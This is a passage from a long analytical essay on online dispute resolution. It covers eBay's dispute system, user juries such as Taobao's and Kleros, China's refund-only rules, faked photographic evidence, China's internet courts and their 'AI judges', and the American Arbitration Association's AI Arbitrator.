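The eBay figure that Vos cites, 60 million disputes a year, is old and seems to come from *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), the slides for a talk. Rule, who then worked for both eBay and PayPal, put the caseload at more than 60 million a year, with software alone resolving 90% and most cases ending amicably. The slides gave no source or fuller breakdown.

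Other writers then repeated the number. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2013) wrote of well over 60 million, but put the automated share at over 80%. Del Duca and colleagues used the number again in 2014 and added that transactions were growing by about 13% a year. At that rate, 60 million in 2010 would have become about 98 million by 2014. In February 2015 the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, proposed an online court for claims of up to £25,000 in England and Wales, and The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, compared the plan with eBay's 60 million. Rule had given the number earlier, but his 2017 article cites a BBC report from February 2015 as its source.

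It also fits poorly with Rule's other figures. If 60 million disputes came from about 1% of purchases, eBay users were making 6 billion purchases a year. With sales of some $80 billion, the average purchase would have been only about $13, yet the average dispute concerned $100. The true total may well have been in the tens of millions, but nobody outside the company can confirm it, and it is a poor guide to the number in 2026.

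If most of these 60 million cases ended amicably, fewer than 30 million can have ended in a ruling of any kind. Del Duca and colleagues report that tens of millions a year were "unpaid item" cases, in which a seller reported that the winner of an auction had not paid, rather than complaints about goods. The seller lost only a fee, usually 1% to 2% of the price. The buyer had seven days to respond, and the seller could then give the buyer a strike. Too many strikes in too short a time led to suspension.

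Software ran all of this without judging who was right. The seller imposed the strike, and the program recorded it. eBay automatically granted every buyer's first appeal, without telling buyers that it would. Rule reports that 98% of appeals were first appeals, so staff rarely had to read one. This was a sensible way to treat an occasional mistake, but it does not show that software can decide contested facts.

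### Who or what decides the rest

Simple rules decide some of the remaining cases. In 2015, eBay said that its algorithms followed the same steps as its staff and would reach the same result, according to ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015).

At least until recently, staff resolved most disputes that needed a ruling, each working alone through a decision tree, according to *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020), a study by academics and eBay researchers. Some cases took so long that a person could finish only a few an hour. If a tenth of 60 million cases a year went to staff who cleared five an hour, the work would occupy nearly 700 people full time.

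One of their examples shows why people stayed in the process. A buyer paid $143 for a phone, complained that the box had arrived empty and sent photographs of it. A staff member looked up the buyer's history, found eight open claims about empty boxes, all for similar items, and ruled for the seller. The pattern is strong evidence of fraud, but it does not prove that this box was full, and it came from records that only eBay could search. A court would normally have to show the buyer that evidence before ruling.

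Tsurel and colleagues found that sellers won 59.6% of 72,023 eBay disputes in which staff had actively ruled for one side, although sellers often complain that eBay always sides with buyers. The sample leaves out settlements and cases that sellers lost by not responding, so the figure doesn't measure how sellers do overall.

The researchers then trained a program to predict these rulings. When it predicted the outcome it was trained to detect, it was right about 89% of the time. Whether the seller had a credit card on file was among the features most closely correlated with the outcome. That may help predict what eBay's staff will decide, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a phone was in its box.

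Buyers appear to accept the system. *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (Rule, 2013) compared several hundred thousand buyers' spending in the three months before and after a given month. Spending rose by about 8% among buyers who had no dispute that month and 14% among those who filed one. Buyers who settled with the seller increased their spending most, by 17%, and even those who lost increased theirs more than buyers with no dispute. Only buyers who waited over six weeks for a result had lower spending growth than buyers with no dispute.

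Rule concludes that a quick process builds trust whatever the result. However, the comparison was not randomized, and people who file disputes may simply be more enthusiastic shoppers. It also measures only accepted legitimacy, and only among buyers.

### Juries of users

Some marketplaces let other users decide disputes. Taobao, the main marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, began using volunteers with verified accounts in 2012. In an early version, up to 31 volunteers could vote, and the first side to reach 16 votes won. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, asks its user panels only whether a restaurant has good grounds to object to a bad review.

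*CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 6,000 cases from an unnamed platform where seventeen volunteers review the evidence and decide by majority vote. Sellers won 62.6% of the cases, although buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence. The paper suggests that sellers, as professionals, may know better which evidence counts. If so, repeat players keep an advantage even when the company no longer decides the cases. Alternatively, many of the buyers' complaints may have been weak.

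The argument for a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each of 17 jurors independently has a chance p of being right, the chance that the majority is right is the sum, for every k from 9 to 17, of C(17, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁷⁻ᵏ, where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of 17. With p at 60%, the panel is right about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for a panel of three. The larger panel's advantage depends on the jurors making different mistakes. A convincing forged photograph may fool most of them, in which case adding jurors barely helps.

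Kleros is a dispute service that pays jurors to decide cases. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger on which programs can hold and pay out money. Anyone can volunteer as a juror by depositing Kleros's digital token, and a program picks jurors at random, with better odds for larger deposits. The first panel usually has three jurors. Those who vote with the majority share the fees and part of the minority's deposits. A party can pay more to appeal to a panel of seven, then 15, with each new panel one juror more than double the last. If the parties placed the disputed money in the program beforehand, the winner receives it automatically.

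Kleros rewards jurors for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Let q be a juror's estimate of the chance that most others will vote for the buyer, f the reward for being in the majority and d the deposit at risk. On average, voting for the buyer is worth q × f − (1 − q) × d, and voting for the seller is worth (1 − q) × f − q × d. Voting for the buyer is therefore worth more whenever q is above one half, whatever the juror believes about the case. Kleros relies on the truth being the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. That is plausible when the evidence is clear, but when it isn't, a juror does best by guessing at the others' prejudices. Researchers have since used Kleros cases to test language models.

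Human panels are also slow. The platform that Sun and colleagues studied typically needs several days to recruit 17 volunteers, so they used a language model to simulate a panel of 17 jurors, gave each a different character and let them discuss the case for up to three rounds. The panel's verdicts matched the human majority in 73% of test cases, compared with 64% for the best single model. Always ruling for the seller would have matched about 63%, and most single models did worse than that.

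### Refunds without returns

Marketplaces can use their verdicts to compete for buyers, as Pinduoduo did with its "refund only" rule. The company introduced the rule in 2021 for perishable goods (TechNode, 2025). Buyers could apply within 15 days of receipt for a refund without returning the goods (Caixin, 2024). The rule was partly meant to pressure merchants who sold counterfeit or shoddy products. By the end of 2023, Taobao, JD.com and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had adopted similar rules.

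Fan (2025) notes in *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* that the platform could order such a refund without the merchant's approval. Many merchants complained that platforms did so without investigating properly. Buyers soon found ways to exploit these refunds, and Caixin (2024) reported hourly posts offering to get people up to 40% off a purchase by triggering a refund on false grounds.

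Merchants fought these refunds through lawsuits and protests. Chinese courts handled around 500 disputes over them between 2021 and July 2024, nearly half of them in 2023, according to KrASIA. That July, hundreds of small sellers protested at the Guangzhou office of Temu, the overseas marketplace of Pinduoduo's owner, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Refund Without Returns' Temu Ordered to Revise by Chinese Authorities*. Merchants also used the rule against Pinduoduo, which invented it, by sending so many refund requests to one of its own shops, the Duoduo Welfare Shop, that the shop closed within hours of opening.

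The government sided with the merchants. New rules from September 2024 barred platforms from imposing unreasonable restrictions on merchants' transactions and prices, and the market regulator and the commerce ministry directed Pinduoduo's owner to fix its practice of granting refunds without returns, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. On 22 April 2025, Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou asked for public comment on new refund rules, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Chinese E-Commerce Platforms to End Refund-Without-Returns* (2025) cites a Reuters report that officials had told the platforms to stop by July, after which only the merchant could start such a refund. Buyers can still get a refund and keep the goods if the merchant agrees, according to Dao Insights.

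The change may have been smaller in practice. For a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers. One platform worker described approving most refund-only appeals of up to 20 yuan (about £2) almost automatically. Merchants said platforms still stepped into conversations after a few messages and refunded the buyer. They also said they seldom won an appeal unless a lot of money was at stake, and found it very hard to recover the money once a case had closed, even if the returned goods showed fraud. Some of the events described may predate the reform, and people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer for interviews.

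The merchants are angry because their margins are thin. A fruit seller in the study made about one yuan on each order. If an order sells for 20 yuan, a false refund costs the seller 19 yuan, which is the profit on 19 other orders. The business loses money if more than one order in 20 ends this way. Contesting a refund costs more in staff time than the seller could recover. Merchants also worry about their shop's ranking, and several said they would rather pay a buyer ten yuan than risk a bad review that would lower it.

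Merchants are repeat players, who are usually thought to have the advantage. They lost here because the platform is a bigger repeat player than any of them and wanted to please buyers. A marketplace's verdicts can therefore favor either side, depending on which one the company is more afraid of losing.

### Altered photographs

Refund-only rules treat a photograph of a defect as good evidence, and image generators have made such photographs very easy to fake. Zhang and colleagues heard of computer-made mould on durians and cracks on shoes, and of one doctored picture that a buyer had sent to four shops. Merchants looked for physically implausible damage, such as a plastic phone case snapped neatly down the middle, or asked for video from several angles. Buyers often refused, and merchants could not compel them. Platform workers had no dedicated tool for spotting AI images and often asked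 a colleague whether a picture looked wrong.

Sellers and hosts can fake evidence too. The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) first reported the case of a London academic whose Airbnb host accused her of causing thousands of pounds' worth of damage to a flat she rented in 2025. Airbnb at first told her to pay £5,314, according to PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025). She appealed, pointing out that two photographs of the same cracked coffee table did not match, and offered sworn testimony from someone who had been with her at checkout.

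Airbnb changed its decision only after The Guardian asked about the case. Vice reports that the company gave way five days later, then raised its offer from $670 to $1,140 and finally to a full refund of about $5,700. It also apologised and began an internal review of how it had handled the case. The host did not respond to questions, and the claim that the photographs were altered with AI remains the guest's allegation. But anyone who compared the two pictures could see that they didn't match, and a witness was available. Airbnb had a chance to check both when the guest appealed.

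Some appeals need someone to gather or test evidence, because a second look at the same file will often produce the same mistake. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) applies this idea to sellers' appeals that a first reviewer has rejected. It argues that what looks like a reasoning error is often missing information, which the second reviewer finds by checking supplier registries, invoices and transaction records. The paper proposes having a language model work through such checks before it decides an appeal.

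The system is still designed to match the second reviewer's judgment. The eBay program and the simulated jury are similarly designed to learn from or reproduce past decisions on the platform. If those decisions favoured buyers, or relied too readily on photographs, a program could score very well while repeating the same mistake faster.

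## China's internet courts and what their "AI judges" do

A Chinese shopper who loses a dispute decided by a marketplace's staff or a jury of its users can still sue. In three cities the lawsuit may go to an *internet court*, a state court that does almost all of its work online. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, set up the first in August 2017 in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, and added courts in Beijing and Guangzhou in September 2018. China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025) still listed only those three.

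Human judges decide the cases in China's internet courts. Chinese courts use a lot of software, some of which appears on screen in a judge's robe. Some foreign news reports have described the internet courts as places where AI passes judgment, but these reports tend to confuse several kinds of program with one another and with the human judge.

### Which disputes they hear now

The Supreme People's Court changed the types of cases that the internet courts hear from 1 November 2025. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* (2025) translates the new rules. The courts still hear disputes over purchases made through e-commerce platforms, services agreed and supplied online, and domain names. They gained disputes over data, personal information, virtual property and unfair competition online. They lost most online copyright disputes, along with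 cases about online loans, injuries and damage caused by defective products bought on platforms, and ordinary online defamation.

A Hangzhou customer whose table never arrives can still use the internet court, but if a phone bought on the same platform catches fire, the claim for the damaged house now belongs in an ordinary local court. The Supreme People's Court wants the three internet courts to concentrate on new and complex cases and leave routine ones to other courts. That makes them less like small claims courts than they were, although online procedure has spread. *Online Courts in China* (Gao and Xu, 2025) describes a system, in place since 2020, that lets litigants in any Chinese court choose between online and offline for every step of a civil case.

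### A case from filing to enforcement

Suppose the Hangzhou customer paid 4,000 yuan (about £400) for the table. The customer opens an account on the court's website and proves their identity. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2018 rules for internet courts, they can do this through a match against an identity document, a biometric check such as a face scan, or the state's identity service. The customer then fills in the claim and uploads the evidence.

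The court next has to notify the seller. *China's E-Justice Revolution* (Judicature, 2021) reports that delivering documents used to take up to 80% of clerks' working time in some places, and that delivery could take up to three months when the court had to publish an announcement. Electronic delivery is much quicker. Some local courts also locked the recipient's phone until the person confirmed receipt, which critics compared to a computer virus. The lock is a heavy-handed way to solve a problem that also affects Estonia's payment orders, where a message can reach an account that the debtor rarely opens.

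Most of the evidence, such as the order, the payment and the chat with the seller, already exists as data. The 2018 rules require platforms to supply the data a court needs, so the judge need not rely on a customer's screenshot. A party can also deposit a file with a *judicial blockchain*. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and records it with the time in a ledger copied across several institutions. At trial the court computes the hash again, and a match shows that nobody has changed the file since the deposit.

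Kleros uses a public blockchain that anyone can join, but a judicial blockchain admits only members its host approves. The Supreme People's Court's own chain had 27 members, 21 of them courts. Depositing a webpage can cost as little as 1 yuan, whereas having a notary certify one could cost the whole 4,000 yuan at stake. But a matching hash cannot show that the file was genuine when it was deposited, so a buyer who doctors a photograph before depositing it will pass the check. Courts used the system little at first, considering blockchain evidence in only about 400 cases from June 2018 to December 2019, although people had deposited more than 180 million files on the Supreme People's Court's chain alone.

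The hearing usually takes place by video. If everyone agrees, the parties can also answer questions in writing or record their statements at different times. Under rules from 2021, a court can hold an entire hearing asynchronously only in simple cases where nobody disputes the main facts. *China's E-Justice Revolution* mentions drawbacks of video hearings such as dropped connections, judges who cannot easily read facial expressions, and cross-examinations that turn into something like an online quarrel.

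A human judge then decides the case. Under China's Civil Procedure Law, a simple money claim as small as this one normally goes through a small claims procedure, in which the first judgment is final. In larger cases the loser can appeal to the city's intermediate court. If the seller still refuses to pay, the customer has to ask the court to enforce the judgment, as in England. Chinese courts have stronger tools than a county court bailiff, since they can bar a debtor from luxury spending and publish the names of people who default. Even so, enforcement made up 29% of all the cases Chinese courts finished in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report (2026). An online court makes it cheaper to win a judgment, but it doesn't hold the buyer's money as a marketplace does.

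### The avatar

In June 2019 the Beijing Internet Court introduced an on-screen "AI judge" to receive litigants and answer routine questions about procedure. It was a computer-generated woman with a face and voice modelled on a real judge's. That December, officials in Hangzhou showed foreign journalists a black-robed avatar at a pre-trial meeting. It asked the defendant whether he objected to the plaintiff's blockchain evidence, and he said he did not. The officials said human judges monitored such sessions and made the important rulings.

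Other courts use a robot in the lobby. *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (Chen and Li, 2020) describes one called Xiao Fa, which more than a hundred courts had installed when the paper was written. It explains legal terms in everyday language, and its makers gave it a child's voice to calm people down.

These programs handle procedure and do not decide cases. In August 2019 the website RADII nevertheless ran the headline "China Now Has AI-Powered Judges", which *China's E-Justice Revolution* cites as an example of misleading coverage. Similar coverage made Estonia's "robot judge" famous, although, unlike China's avatars, it had never appeared on a screen.

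A scripted question can still affect the result. Chinese judges generally accept electronic evidence as authentic if the other side does not object. A seller without a lawyer who tells an avatar "no objection" may therefore have conceded the most important point in the case. If the seller misunderstood the question, a program that only follows a script won't detect it.

### The tools behind the judge

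Since January 2018, software has shown judges earlier cases similar to the one they are deciding. Official media put its accuracy at 63.7% overall and 85.5% for the ten most common types of civil and criminal case. But in *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*, a Judicature International interview about the 2020 study, Chen reports that judges complained the suggested cases were of the right general kind but not close enough to help.

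Other tools draft parts of judgments. In 2020, Chen and Li described programs that wrote the background and procedural history. In 2025, Chinese state media reported that a system at a court in Kunshan, a city near Shanghai, was producing more than 70% of a draft judgment. State media have reason to present the courts as modern, and the number is hard to interpret without knowing what the system wrote. A Chinese civil judgment starts with the parties, their lawyers and the filing record, then summarises the claims, arguments and evidence before giving the judge's reasoning. Software could fill 70% of a draft with the material that precedes the reasoning and leave the whole decision to the judge. It could also reach 70% by writing the reasoning, leaving the judge to correct names and dates.

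The tool that comes closest to deciding small disputes may be a terminal that people use before a judge sees the case. Many courthouses have these terminals. A would-be claimant enters the facts and gets an estimated chance of winning, based on judgments in similar cases, along with the likely expense, time and damage to relationships. Some terminals also write the claim. Chen and Li describe a company representative in Beijing who saw a high probability of losing and immediately asked for mediation.

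Under economists' rule for when to sue, an error in that estimate can lead a customer to give up a worthwhile claim. Suppose pursuing the 4,000 yuan would cost the customer 1,600 yuan in fees and time. Suing makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 40%. If the terminal estimates 35%, a sensible customer will drop the claim or settle for little. If the true chance was 50%, the customer gave up a claim worth 400 yuan after costs (half of 4,000, less 1,600). Because the case never reaches a judge, the court doesn't learn of the error.

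Mediation by judges has its own problems. Courts long rewarded judges for persuading parties to settle, and Chen and Li document judges who used delay, warnings of an unfavourable judgment and private meetings to push people into agreements they later regretted. A percentage on a screen puts less pressure on the parties than a judge who wants a settlement and will decide the case if there isn't one.

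### An aid only

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) governs how Chinese courts use AI. Its fifth point, in the official English translation, is that "AI shall not make judicial decision substituting for the judge in any case", however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only for reference, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it. Users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

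The same document encourages courts to develop tools that generate and review legal documents and assist in every type of case. It sets no minimum for how much of a judgment the judge must write or how long a judge must spend checking a draft. A judge who signs an unread draft would break the spirit of the rule, but this would be hard to prove. Briggs and Vos saw this weakness in the middle degree of automation. Making judges responsible gives them a reason to read carefully, but it does not remove the weakness, because judges with a long queue of cases also have a reason to read quickly.

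The Supreme People's Court has kept to this position. Its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that developers of trial systems must proceed prudently and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin reported in *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). The court's September 2026 guidelines on AI instead cover the liability of people and companies for things like deepfakes, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

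AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, have made the risk more concrete. In May 2026, a group from Shenzhen's intermediate court and several research institutions published a guide to them. Meng and Liu (2026), who drafted it, see uses for agents in routine work such as delivering documents and entering data, but warn that agents could "hollow out" the core powers of judges.

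In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court required lawyers in a civil case to fully disclose their use of AI, then issued guidelines for everyone taking part in its cases, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. The 2022 Opinions, however, do not require judges to tell the parties which parts of a judgment a program drafted.

### Whom litigants would believe

Chen and Li also surveyed about 1,000 internet users, recruited online, and interviewed more than 100 people going in or out of legal aid clinics. More than half of those surveyed had heard that courts publish their judgments online, and many had visited the site. The interviewers asked people whom they would believe if a machine and a human expert gave different predictions about a case. Most chose the human, because a lawyer can ask questions and look at the whole dispute. A minority preferred the machine, which they thought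 was impartial and knew was cheaper.

People on their way to see a legal adviser probably trust human advisers more than most people do, so the sample likely overstates the preference for humans. The question was also hypothetical for those who had never used such a machine, and the study predates today's language models. The study does show that the appeal of machines in China rests partly on doubts about human judges and lawyers. A court that introduces software to win trust may therefore succeed even if the software is poor.

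### How much faster, and for whom

In its first year, to 17 August 2018, the Hangzhou court took 12,074 cases and decided 10,391 with about 20 full-time judges, or roughly 520 decisions per judge. The average Chinese judge had 85 cases in 2015. The court's hearings averaged 28 minutes and its cases 38 days, compared with two hours and 76 days for civil cases elsewhere. These are its own figures, and they compare online shopping disputes with civil lawsuits of all kinds. Chen is openly sceptical when courts announce that they have halved the time a case takes.

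Huabing Li, the economist whose estimate of growing caseloads appears earlier, makes a fairer comparison, between the three cities and others whose courts hear the same kinds of internet dispute. Cases in the three cities became about 13% shorter relative to the others. Huabing Li's paper gives 14.43%, but the underlying estimate, a fall of 0.135 in the logarithm of duration, works out at 12.6%. Most of the official halving therefore probably reflects easier cases.

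Li's other results need similar care:

| What Li measured | Estimated effect of an internet court | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per half year | Up by 1,695, or by 1,078 to 1,506 with other methods | Some courts publish more of their judgments than others |
| Share of cases that were appeals | Down 11 percentage points | The result is only weakly significant |
| Quality score out of 100, given by a language model | Hangzhou up 1.6, Beijing down 5.7, Guangzhou down 3.0 | The model saw only the text of the judgment |

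The rise in cases is the best supported of these findings. Li reran the analysis 1,000 times with randomly chosen cities and dates, and almost all of the false effects were near zero. But the data come from the official judgments website, and Chen points out that courts do not upload every judgment and that the share they upload varies by province. If the new courts, which were showcases, published a larger share than others, that accounts for part of the rise. Contracts can also name an internet court that has a real connection with the dispute, so some lawsuits may have moved from other cities.

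Li reads fewer appeals as a sign of fairness. The drop could also mean that more cases went through the small claims procedure, which allows no appeal, or that losers thought an appeal over a small sum wasn't worth the trouble. The average appeal share across all cities was 10%, so a fall of 11 percentage points is possible only if the three cities started unusually high or appeals rose elsewhere.

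The quality scores come from a model that Alibaba built, and the only court whose score rose was in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city. Li suggests that the Hangzhou court tried harder because it was the first internet court and was closely watched. Nothing in the study points to bias in the model, but because the court often hears Alibaba's cases, the study should have used another company's software, or at least a second model as a check. A model also cannot determine from a well-written judgment whether the facts in it are true, such as whether a purchased table was delivered.

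Li found that cases with lawyers rose by 1,085 per half year, against 582 for cases without. Lawyers already appeared in about 64% of the cases in Li's data, and cases with lawyers made up 65% of the increase, so the two groups seem to have grown roughly in proportion. Cheaper procedure brought in more of both but did not close the gap between them.

### Supervision from above

Critics worry that software gives senior officials too much control over individual judges. The 2022 Opinions call for tools that warn of "deviation" from the usual standards of judgment, and the Supreme People's Court is moving every court onto one national platform that lets it collect trial data in real time. The court says it wants to shift from checking cases afterwards to giving warnings while they are under way. Court leaders reviewed 14.2 million cases in 2025, equal to about two fifths of the 36.2 million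 that courts finished that year.

A judge who departs from the software's pattern may have to explain why, while one who follows it usually won't, even if the pattern is wrong for the case. So a program can influence verdicts without deciding any of them, and the formal right to ignore its advice protects judges less than it seems to.

The courts say supervision protects litigants from inconsistent rulings and from misconduct. In 2025 the authorities punished 995 local court staff for misconduct involving their judicial or enforcement powers. The Supreme People's Court also says that regions which had used the national platform for more than six months had lower appeal rates than the country as a whole. In a dispute over a missing table, consistency matters a great deal and few officials will care who wins. Supervision is more dangerous when a party is powerful locally, or when many small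 claims together embarrass the government. Its warnings may catch corrupt judges or discourage independent ones, depending on who reads them, and outsiders cannot see who does.

### Fewer lawyers in between

Chen and Li also object that fewer people consult lawyers when a phone app explains the law and drafts the claim. Lawyers notice when many clients have the same complaint, and they can bring those clients together, publicise a bad practice and press for a new rule. Software that handles each claimant separately may give everyone better access to a court while making it harder to change the law. In China this also suits the government, which encourages people to claim their rights individually but distrusts organised groups. Chen and Li don't accuse the government of designing the technology for that purpose.

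Shitong Qiao, the law professor who interviewed them, was not entirely persuaded, and Chen conceded that the effect was not happening on a massive scale. Published judgments can also bring people together. After the case of a woman in Xuzhou, internet users found hundreds of rulings on kidnapped women and exposed how light the sentences had been. Li's caseload data also show no withdrawal by lawyers, at least up to 2020. The loss of a lawyer matters least in small shopping claims, because few people could ever afford one for a 4,000-yuan claim.

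### Alibaba's court technology

The Hangzhou court relies on technology from Gongdao, an Alibaba subsidiary, and Alibaba is a party to most of the online disputes the court resolves, according to *China's E-Justice Revolution*. Alibaba also helped build Hangzhou's judicial blockchain, as the search company Baidu did in Beijing and the online retailer JD.com did in Guangzhou. The Supreme People's Court developed its national chain with Ant Financial, another Alibaba affiliate. A customer suing Alibaba in Hangzhou may therefore log in through software from one part of the group, rely on order records from another, and face Alibaba's lawyers in the hearing.

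The suppliers do not choose the judges or write the judgments, and blockchain copies held by several courts would make it hard for one company to alter a record secretly. Chinese courts do sometimes rule against big platforms. According to the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report, a case in a Sichuan court led several platforms to correct unfair refund rules. But Sichuan has no internet court, so the case is weak evidence about Hangzhou's internet court.

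The most useful comparison would be between Alibaba's win rate in Hangzhou's internet court and its win rate in similar cases in ordinary courts, but nobody seems to have published it. Much of the data exists, since Li has collected more than 114,000 internet-related judgments. A higher win rate in Hangzhou would be a reason to look at what the software shows the judge, though it would not prove favouritism, because Alibaba might settle its weak cases there.

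## How a language model drafts an arbitration award

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has run private arbitrations in the United States since 1926, offers machine drafting openly and requires both sides to choose it, whereas Chinese courts need not disclose it. Its AI Arbitrator opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitration institution uses to generate awards. Several other institutions, such as the Vienna and Stockholm arbitration bodies, had by then issued guidelines on AI.

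The service's name is misleading, because a language model summarises the case, analyses it and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator can change any part of the draft before signing. This puts the service at the middle degree of automation. The American Arbitration Association describes the model's role in two ways. According to its *AI Arbitrator* page, the tool acts "mainly as an analytical and summarizing tool". Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), parties who opt in consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision" for the human to review, revise and finalise. The second description seems more accurate, since a draft award already contains a result.

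### Opting in

Suppose a tiler in Ohio lays a new floor in a café and sends an invoice for $18,000. Seven weeks later, some of the tiles come loose. The café owner refuses to pay and gets a repair quote of $7,400, of which $5,500 would fix the floor and $1,900 would buy better tiles than the contract required. Suppose also that the correct award is $12,500, the price less the $5,500.

The tiler files the claim online with a short description, the sum claimed and a fee of $2,500. If their contract provides for arbitration by the association, the tiler attaches it. If not, both sides have to sign an agreement to arbitrate. The owner then has ten business days to accept the AI process and answer the claim. If the owner accepts but then stops responding, the case proceeds and the owner can lose. If the owner never accepts, the AI process doesn't go ahead. The case moves to the association's ordinary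 arbitration if the contract requires it, and the tiler gets the $2,500 back. Silence therefore has a much weaker effect here than in an Estonian payment order, where a debtor who doesn't respond has in effect agreed.

The first mistake could be choosing this process. Suppose the tiler says the concrete underneath was damp and the owner insisted on going ahead despite a warning by phone. The tiler can say this in a written statement and the owner can deny it in another, but nobody will question either of them. If the case depends on that phone call, both would do better with a hearing. The parties can see this before they opt in, and the association can remove a case that does not fit the platform.

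### Documents and summaries

Each side then uploads its argument, evidence and any law it relies on. The tiler goes first, the owner answers, and the tiler replies. If the owner also claims money from the tiler, that counterclaim costs another $2,500 and gives the owner one more reply.

Under the rules, both the model and the human arbitrator consider only what a party includes in these submissions, which people without lawyers can easily miss. A tiler who attached the contract when filing the claim may assume that it is on the record, but has to select it again. Otherwise the decision may be made without it, and the tiler is the person best placed to notice the omission.

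The model summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and each party checks and can edit the summary of its own material. The model then writes a summary of the whole case, with the parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on this summary, and their comments go to the human arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) call the parties the first level of human oversight.

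This check probably works well for errors that hurt one of the parties. Suppose the contract gives the owner 60 days to report defects in writing. The tiler finished on 1 March and the owner emailed photographs on 20 April, 50 days later. If the timeline puts the email on 20 May, the complaint looks 20 days late and the owner could lose the whole defence. The owner has a strong reason to catch the error, but the tiler has no reason to point it out, so the protection depends on how carefully the owner reads a document that looks finished and official.

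### The part the parties don't see

The AI Arbitrator also picks the human who will check its work, from the association's national roster. That person must disclose anything that might cast doubt on their impartiality. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*, the software proposes a conflict checklist for the parties to review. If the list leaves out the adhesive manufacturer, an arbitrator who used to work for that company might not notice the conflict, though the parties could. Nothing suggests that the software tends to pick arbitrators who rarely change its drafts, but assigning arbitrators at random would rule this out.

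The model lists the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the list. Here they might be whether the owner complained in time, whether the tiler's work caused the damage, and what the repair should cost. The model then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. Finally, the model drafts an award with brief reasons. The award can cover damages, lawyers' fees and the split of the arbitration costs. Before the launch, the American Arbitration Association promised in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that drafts would cite the record.

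The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. Suppose the summary correctly reports that the owner relies on a $7,400 quote and that the tiler objects to paying for better tiles, and both sides approve it. The model then overlooks the objection and deducts the full $7,400, which leaves the tiler with $10,600 instead of $12,500. Only the arbitrator can catch this mistake before it becomes an award. A citation to the quote helps if the arbitrator opens the document and sees that it lists two items, but it would look just as reassuring to an arbitrator who didn't open it.

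The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and has to issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties then have ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. If the award had deducted $5,500 from $18,000 and arrived at $13,500 instead of $12,500, the arbitrator could fix it. But deducting the wrong item from the quote is probably a decision on the claim, which the arbitrator cannot reopen. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses in any later lawsuit, so the tiler could not have them testify about whether anyone read the quote.

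The two sides can avoid some of this risk by agreeing at the start that the award will be advisory. Neither can then use it as evidence in another case, and a court can enforce it only if both agree.

### Faults the association has published

Ordinary software bugs can also cause mistakes. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026 list dozens of repairs to the platform and four faults that remained. The table applies some of these to the café floor case.

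| Fault | Status in July 2026 | What it could do in this case | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filing form chose a binding award by default | Fixed | The tiler accepts a binding award without meaning to | The tiler, while filing |
| The case page may wrongly state that the claimant filed no position statement | Open | The tiler seems to have argued nothing | The tiler or the arbitrator |
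| The arbitrator's AI assistant could give the same answer about different documents | Fixed | A question about the repair quote brings back an answer about the invoice | The arbitrator, by opening the quote |
| Arbitrators could go on to the sums before giving the required feedback on key issues | Fixed | The $7,400 deduction goes through unexamined | The arbitrator |
| The award stage could use an analysis that was not yet complete | Fixed | The award ignores the argument about better tiles | The arbitrator |
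| The analysis of key issues may not appear | Open | The arbitrator has to work without it | The arbitrator |

The association deserves credit for publishing such a list, which few of the systems described so far have matched. The fourth fault is the most worrying, because the promise of human judgment depends on the arbitrator doing that review. A program can now block the next screen until the arbitrator has entered some feedback, but it can't ensure that the feedback is thoughtful.

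### Fifteen hundred past awards

AAA-ICDR (2025) announced before the launch that it had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, helped build it. Two lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) gave the number as about 1,400 cases, all decided on documents. The figures may differ because one counts awards and the other counts cases.

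Fifteen hundred awards are far too few to teach a program language, so the system must be built on an existing general language model. "Trained" could then mean that the developers adjusted this model on the awards, or that they used the awards to write and test its instructions. The labelled examples presumably show which passages of an award state an issue, weigh the evidence or apply a contract term. The system also uses a library of structured prompts, prepared instructions that take the model through a legal analysis in a fixed order. For the café, the model might first be told to determine what the contract required, then what evidence there is of bad work, and then what the repair is worth.

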